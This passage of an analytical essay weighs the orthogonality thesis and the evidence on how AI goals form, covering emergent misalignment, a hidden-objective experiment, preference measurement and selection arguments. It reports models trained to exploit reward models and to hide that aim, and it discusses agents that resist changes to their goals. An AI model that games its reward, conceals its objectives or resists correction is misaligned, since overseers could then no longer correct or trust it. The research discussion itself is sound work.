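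Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, and fine-tuning on narrow data raised the figure by 0.10 to 0.85. When Graham and colleagues asked a model trained on insecure code who it was, its 20 answers described five incompatible identities. Another model, trained on harmless facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?", so it had apparently learned to mention Hitler rather than to identify as him.

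Some of this inconsistency may come from general damage to the model's abilities, since the insecure-code model also lost 16 points on a test of school mathematics. It is still hard to say what goal a model has if it describes itself differently each time it is asked. The work on narrow and broad solutions therefore shows which habits a network learns most easily, but not what it would take to give a capable planner a narrow or broad final goal.

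### Teaching a model what reward models like

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) taught a model a much stranger aim, which was to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the networks that score another model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they first trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about how reward models score answers. One was that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate. Another was that they penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. Further training taught the model to hide its aim, and researchers then tried to discover it.

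Putting chocolate in recipes and avoiding a feature of Kotlin have nothing obvious in common, so a model with no beliefs about reward models would have to learn them as two separate habits. If the model believes that reward models rate both highly, it can treat them as ways of pursuing a single aim, which is to do whatever reward models rate highly. This aim is short because the details are in the model's beliefs about the world. The model still has to store those details, but it would need to learn only a new belief to apply the aim to a new case. Christiano's hypothetical agent that wants whatever is in the envelope has the same kind of goal.

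*Diff Mining* looked for traces of this training by comparing the probabilities that the model and an earlier version of it gave to words. The words that stood out included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", and several of the highest-ranked were forms of "AI", the theme that connects the 52 beliefs. This fits the idea that the model had a common concept for these beliefs, but it is weak evidence about the model's aim, because a model that had only learned a lot about AI reward models might show the same traces.

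The hidden-objective experiment mainly shows that developers can teach a language model an aim no one would expect it to have by first teaching it what the aim is about. To find out whether this makes the aim easier to teach, researchers would have to train a second model on the same 52 habits without first teaching it the beliefs, and compare how much training each model needed.

### Measuring a model's preferences

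Another approach is to look for goals that a model has acquired without anyone choosing them. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models thousands of choices between two outcomes. They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers, which treats the value of each outcome as varying randomly around an average. If outcomes A and B have averages μ_A and μ_B and variances σ_A² and σ_B², the chance of choosing A is

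P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. The formula fits badly if a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The fit improved steadily as models grew larger. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data. If they are right, the finding bears on how likely capable models are to develop consistent preferences. It doesn't show whether some preferences are harder to develop than others, because every outcome the models chose between was described in ordinary language.

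The paper also examines whether different models' utilities converge. Shared training data could explain convergence, as it could the similarities between networks' representations, and so could developers training these models to behave in similar ways. Convergence wouldn't necessarily mean that intelligence leads to particular values.

Graham and colleagues describe several criticisms of the method. A model with no preference between the outcomes still has to pick one, so its answers may depend on faint associations with the wording. In one of the original tests, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and when Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) improved the outcome a model had preferred. A model that chooses A over B should also choose a better version of A over B, but models at every level of ability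 often didn't. A good fit to one set of choices therefore doesn't guarantee that the model would rank slightly different outcomes sensibly.

Two other studies from 2026 raise doubts about whether stated preferences guide what models do. Trhlik and colleagues found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on its current task. Zhou and Ackerman found that a model's stated preferences don't predict how it behaves on real tasks. An agent's final goal should affect its choices in both settings.

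Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are more coherent. Hägele and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into a systematic part and a random part, and found that the random share grew as models became larger and reasoned for longer. Graham and colleagues object that this measure can give unintuitive results, and that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same data. In their own tests, recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the same position all 20 times on 71 to 94 per cent of questions. But Graham and colleagues chose questions that were high-stakes or had clearly desirable answers. A model could answer these consistently without having a stable ranking of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues asked about.

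## Whether a higher cost makes such goals less likely

Needing more memory, computation or training would make non-natural goals rarer only if the process that produces agents penalised these extra requirements, for example through competition between agents or a training method that favours simple solutions. How much rarer they became would depend on the strength of the penalty and on how many such goals there are.

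### From possible agents to likely ones

One complaint about the word "orthogonality" is that it obscures this step, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". The Effective Altruism Forum post that polled readers about the thesis gives the example of Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles asked why, without a specific reason, we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space.

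Developers choose an AI's training data and rewards, and discard systems they don't like, so it is a mistake to treat building an AI as drawing a mind at random, as that question does. The post points out that nearly all developers want an AI that people can live with. If such an AI is about as easy to build as any other, most AIs could turn out that way.

Defenders can reply that this is a criticism of how people use the thesis, since Arbital states it only as a claim about which agents can exist. The AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees, and adds that it would be extreme to claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated. If they were unrelated, a superintelligence would be just as likely as a human to have goals about souls, or about phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off.

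The claim about possibility is still useful against anyone who thinks intelligence guarantees good motives, because one possible counterexample refutes a guarantee. But the complaint applies equally to the asymmetry claim, because we can't tell how likely an agent is to have a goal from the goal's extra cost alone.

### The argument from selection

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* tries to fill this gap with an argument about competition. It distinguishes logical orthogonality, the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists among all possible minds, from empirical orthogonality, the claim that arbitrary, pointless goals are a plausible result of realistic training, self-modification and competition. The essay accepts the first claim and rejects the second. It also accepts that intelligence can exist without human morality, and predicts that the agents that win the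 competition will value intelligence itself.

According to the essay, a highly capable agent that only wants paperclips has to do at least five things:

- learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to beat its rivals
- keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its picture of the world changes
- go on treating paperclips as its final goal after discovering that the goal was an accident of training
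- resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive
- defend its future against rivals that pursue general ability directly

Any agent has to understand the world and defend itself to win, so these tasks are not an extra burden for agents with arbitrary goals. Their rivals also have to keep their own concepts coherent. One commenter notes that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, so an agent that values intelligence has to decide what counts as more of it.

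Keeping the goal and resisting changes to it matter more, because a special difficulty in keeping a goal would count against strong orthogonality. But the essay doesn't show that either is hard. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to refuse any change that would lead to fewer of them. Learning where the goal came from doesn't give the agent a reason to drop it, just as people who learn why evolution gave them a sweet tooth still enjoy cake.

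The essay grants that a paperclip maximiser could do science and gather computing power as means to its goal, but argues that selection also depends on whether an agent's motives hold up under reflection and surprise.

*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* gives a simpler version of the argument. An AI that didn't use resources to make useless paperclips would gradually get better at surviving than the AIs that did, and would displace them. The paper therefore compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a while, but it will never right itself once it falls.

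The size of this effect depends on how the overhead grows. Suppose two agents double their resources in each round, but the one with the odd goal then loses 1 per cent of its total. After 100 rounds it has about 37 per cent as much as its rival. After 1,000 rounds it would have less than a twenty-thousandth as much, but no agent can double its resources that many times. An agent that started with a single atom would use up the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe after about 266 doublings. Selection could continue after that only if agents kept replacing one another.

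If the burden is a fixed set of concepts, its share of the agent halves each time the agent doubles in size. The losses are then 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on, and never total more than 2 per cent, however long the race lasts. The selection argument therefore works only if the burden grows with the agent. Making paperclips would be such a burden, but the agent could postpone it. Even a commenter sympathetic to the essay describes a maximiser that improves its intelligence for most of the universe's history and makes its paperclips near the end.

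Selection may not favour intelligence either. Commenters point out that ants thrive without much of it and that thinking uses energy. One suggests the eventual winners could be "locusts", self-copying probes with just enough intelligence to spread and consume. The author replies that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

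### Nick Land's position

The essay takes its boldest idea from the philosopher Nick Land, who claims that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes" (quoted in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a 2017 post on Malcolm Pollack's blog). These drives, described by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, are aims that are useful for almost any goal, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. Most writers treat them as means, but Land thinks they are the only real ends because, he argues, nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating a means. He considers the drive to become more intelligent the most important.

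Pollack finds the historical claim plausible, since natural selection could have produced love, honour and justice as aids to spreading genes. He objects to Land's claim that looking for purposes outside nature has no prospect of success, because he thinks Land can't know that. He adds that if nature is all there is, he can choose whatever goals he likes, including loving his neighbour.

The history Land describes doesn't support his conclusion very well. If means regularly become ends, evolution can produce final goals that no longer serve as means to anything. For example, someone who saves money for security may become a miser who lets the roof fall in rather than pay for repairs.

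Land also imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee. Land thinks that Gandhi would have to trust something more than thought to refuse, and that he couldn't defend that choice without thinking. But Gandhi can conclude that the pill endangers what he cares about. He relies on thinking whether he takes the pill or refuses it, but that doesn't mean he must want more of it for its own sake.

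A commenter who defends Land suggests that a simple goal might stop controlling a mind if one component scores possible futures by a fixed rule while the others become more intelligent, develop their own drives and find ways around the rule. Something like this may have happened when humans, whose desires evolution shaped, invented contraception. It could happen in an AI, but that doesn't explain why the new drives should all aim at intelligence. The same commenter accepts that an AI might lose its early goals and later settle on another final goal.

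Another commenter suspects that Land assumes final goals exclude one another. An agent can want intelligence for its own sake and also want other things. Some other goals even require growth, such as two friends' wish to remain interesting to each other forever.

### An agent without rivals

The essay treats as the crux a case in which a single agent gains control of everything before any serious rival exists. Competition could not then remove the agent's goal, however pointless. The essay argues that such an agent, often called a singleton, would still need a great deal of intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully model. In the comments, the author compares it to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds but still decayed.

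This shows only that a singleton would need intelligence, and a paperclip maximiser would already seek intelligence as a means to making paperclips. The comparison with empires is also loose, because those empires consisted of people with their own ambitions, while an AI might be able to staff its empire with copies of itself. It is unclear whether those copies would stay loyal over long periods. One commenter adds that control may not be so hard, since the largest organisations on Earth seem to command a growing share of the planet's resources.

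### Whether anyone holds the view, and how to test it

Several commenters complained that the essay attacks a claim few people hold, that we should *expect* a self-improving AI to keep a simple goal it picked up in training. One said that even strong orthogonality is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. This commenter thought it was too obvious to dispute that competition makes some goals more likely than others. Another said that the difficulty of preserving goals through self-modification is central to the usual argument that AI alignment is hard.

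The author replied by asking why people who stress this difficulty for good goals set it aside for bad ones. That is a reasonable challenge, and at least one critic of the essay holds a view like the one it attacks, having endorsed the statement that there is a significant risk of a superintelligence pursuing a valueless goal. But someone can think that risk is significant without expecting the outcome, and the essay gives no figures showing that the risk is small.

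The author lists five findings that would weaken the essay's case:

- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in their concepts.
- Self-modifying systems protect the goals they inherit without drifting towards expanding their options.
- Agents with rigid, narrow targets routinely beat agents that optimise for intelligence.
- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals, in humans or AIs.
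- A single agent locks in a simple goal before selection can act.

The selection argument compares rigid agents with agents that optimise for intelligence, but it omits the most important competitor, a flexible agent that pursues intelligence as a means to an arbitrary goal. If that agent did as well as one that valued intelligence for its own sake, the argument would fail even if every rigid agent lost.

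The evidence from human reflection is mixed. One commenter notes that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after learning quantum mechanics, but another replies that gaining or losing a belief in God can greatly change a person's goals. The author thinks the relevant comparison is a much larger increase in intelligence than a physics course provides. One reader thought the essay sounded right but had trouble stating its claim precisely enough to bet on.

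### Whether evolved intelligence comes with values

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that evolution never separates intelligence from values. Animals have internal tests, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, that stand in for natural selection. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids a poison that might have killed it. These tests also filter for relevance by determining what the animal notices.

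Heylighen argues that without filters of this kind, a reasoner could not examine everything that might be relevant, a difficulty known as the frame problem. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. He concludes that no physical agent could choose its actions by working out how each one affects a single overriding goal.

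If Heylighen is right about animals, evolution is unlikely to produce fine-detail goals directly. Natural selection can favor caring about a difference only if that difference affects survival or reproduction, and whether an even number of molecules in a water bottle is moving left affects neither. Recombined goals could arise more easily, as by-products of concepts and desires that were useful for other reasons.

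But the frame problem shows only that an agent needs shortcuts, and these can serve whatever goal it has. The best chess programs are built only to win at chess, yet they learn from experience which positions are worth examining, and they beat every human player. Heylighen also lists obstacles that a paperclip maximiser would have to consider, including hurricanes, rust, termites and sunspots. Any factory owner faces the same endless list and manages by dealing with the most likely problems. Heylighen could answer that chess is a very small domain, and that good shortcuts for the whole world have to come from broad experience that already contains values.

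He thinks this is true of large language models, which learn knowledge and values together from human writing, so he says the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. He puts the chance that a model asked to maximise paperclip production will propose human flesh as a raw material at zero. That is too confident, given that training on insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o say that AIs should enslave humans. It is plausible, though, that a model that learns from human text is more likely to start with human-like goals than one whose goals are chosen at random. This would make some agents more likely than others, which weak orthogonality allows.

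### Whether learning simplifies goals

An agent's goals might become simpler even if it had no rivals. Ngo presents an argument for this as a version of Yudkowsky's reasoning, without saying that he endorses it. As AIs become more intelligent, they represent the world in a more compressed way, much as a single law of gravitation replaced separate accounts of falling stones and moving planets. If the same pressure acts on goals, they will become simpler too. Ngo suggests that the simplest goals are like wanting to fill the universe with tiny molecular squiggles.

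Under pressure toward simpler goals, an irregular and finely detailed goal, such as a particular map of the heavy atoms in a diamond, would be among the first removed. But the same pressure could also remove human values, which are complicated, and leave a simple goal that is alien to humans, such as making squiggles.

A commenter objected that an agent whose concepts improve will reinterpret its goal as faithfully as it can in the new concepts, and that this is different from compressing the goal. Ngo replied that an agent has to represent its goal somehow, and that he doesn't think goals and beliefs are cleanly separate. In people, he said, wanting something is often much like deeply believing that it would be good, and his brain tries to simplify his moral goals in roughly the way it simplifies his beliefs.

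The effect of a goal's complexity depends largely on whether the agent or its training does the simplifying. No improvement in physics will shorten a list of 36 random bits, so an agent that wants the pattern in the list can simplify its goal only by wanting a different pattern. It has a reason to refuse, because the change would be a loss by its present standards. A training method that penalises complexity, however, changes the network whether or not the change serves the agent's current goal.

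Another commenter doubted that goals become simpler overall. A dog's goals seem more complex than those of a single-celled organism, and ours more complex than a dog's. Mathematicians want to prove theorems that most people can't understand. As an agent's concepts improve, each goal might take fewer bits to state, but the agent might also acquire many goals it couldn't have had before. A very advanced agent's simplest goals might be about abstract mathematical structures rather than physical patterns. If it cared most about those structures, it might fill the universe with computers instead of squiggles.

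### Counting the goals

A preference for simple goals can leave complicated goals common, because there are so many more of them. In Harwood's pixel game, an agent can store any target pattern for the board in 36 bits. Suppose that each extra bit in an agent's description halves its weight, meaning its relative probability of arising, and that c bits are enough to specify that a stored pattern follows. Then:

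weight of one particular pattern = 2^−(c + 36)

number of patterns = 2³⁶

weight of all the patterns together = 2³⁶ × 2^−(c + 36) = 2^−c

The 36 bits make any particular pattern about 69 billion times less likely, but there are about 69 billion patterns, so only the fixed term c makes the class as a whole less likely. A larger board wouldn't change this. With 64 pixels, each pattern would be 2²⁸ times less likely than with 36, but there would be 2²⁸ times as many patterns.

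Most of these patterns are irregular. So with this penalty, we can be almost certain that an agent won't want any particular irregular pattern we name, but it could still want another irregular one.

The class can still be rare if the fixed cost is large. A fixed cost of 30 bits would make it about a billion times less likely. The result also depends on each bit halving the weight, which exactly balances the doubling in the number of patterns. If each bit reduced the weight to 40 per cent instead, the class would become about 3,000 times less likely. At 60 per cent, it would become about 700 times more likely.

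### What training rules out

Training also removes goals that lead to bad results. Suppose the agent is supposed to make the top half of the board black and the bottom half white, but a cover hides a 4-by-4 block in one corner throughout training, so only the other 20 pixels affect the score. To compare three kinds of goal, assume that the tidy goal takes 10 bits and that c is 5. Assume also that adding the exception "but use a stored pattern in this block" takes 8 more bits, and the pattern itself takes another 16.

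| Goals | Bits for each | Number before training | Weight before training | Number that fit training | Weight after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy goal | 10 | 1 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 2⁻¹⁰ |
| Any stored pattern for the whole board | 41 | 2³⁶ | 2⁻⁵ | 2¹⁶ | 2⁻²⁵ |
| Tidy goal with a stored pattern in the block | 34 | 2¹⁶ | 2⁻¹⁸ | 2¹⁶ | 2⁻¹⁸ |

Before training, the stored patterns for the whole board are together 32 times as likely as the tidy goal. After training, the tidy goal is more than 32,000 times as likely as the remaining 65,536 patterns together. So the huge number of strange goals that fit the data is not enough to show that training will probably produce one. One critic of such arguments says they need to address whether the *simplest* function that fits is a bad one.

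Goals that are tidy wherever training checked and arbitrary elsewhere are harder to remove. As a class, they are 256 times less likely than the tidy goal because the exception takes 8 bits to describe. The ratio would be the same for a much larger hidden block that was just as easy to describe. Training could remove more of these goals only by checking more of the board.

### Local search and planning time

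Real training starts with one network and makes many small changes, each intended to reduce the error. It doesn't choose from all possible programs, so the number of goals that fit the data matters much less than which of them training can reach.

For example, suppose a network stores its target as 36 separate numbers, one for each pixel, which start at random. Training corrects the 20 numbers that affect the score and leaves the other 16 unchanged. The network has a 1 in 65,536 chance of ending up with the tidy goal, even though that goal has the shortest description. If another network already has the concept "top half", training may only have to connect it to the network's choice of actions, and the tidy goal becomes the likely result. Language models may be more like the second network when a goal involves things that people often write about. That would fit the finding that models trained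 to give bad advice only about medicine became broadly misaligned again once the penalty was removed.

Developers also choose between finished systems. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that if AI advances very slowly and AIs aren't deceptive, people will delete those that misbehave, which would create evolutionary pressure towards friendliness. But people can only select on behaviour they can see, so this pressure wouldn't remove an AI with a strange goal that made no difference to its behaviour until later.

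A penalty on planning time has a different effect from a penalty on length. Suppose an agent's weight also halves each time its planning time doubles. In the pixel game, every pattern takes about the same time to plan for, so the patterns stay as common as before relative to the tidy goal. If planning time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, the class would be only 36 times less likely on a board of 36 pixels than on a board of one.

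But suppose each agent wants the hash of the board to equal a particular 36-bit number. There are again 2³⁶ such goals, and with a good hash function an agent can do little better than try one board after another, which takes about 2³⁶ attempts on average. The penalty on time now makes each goal about 69 billion times less likely, and the number of goals hasn't grown to make up for it. These goals would be rare even as a class, unlike goals that an agent can pursue one detail at a time.
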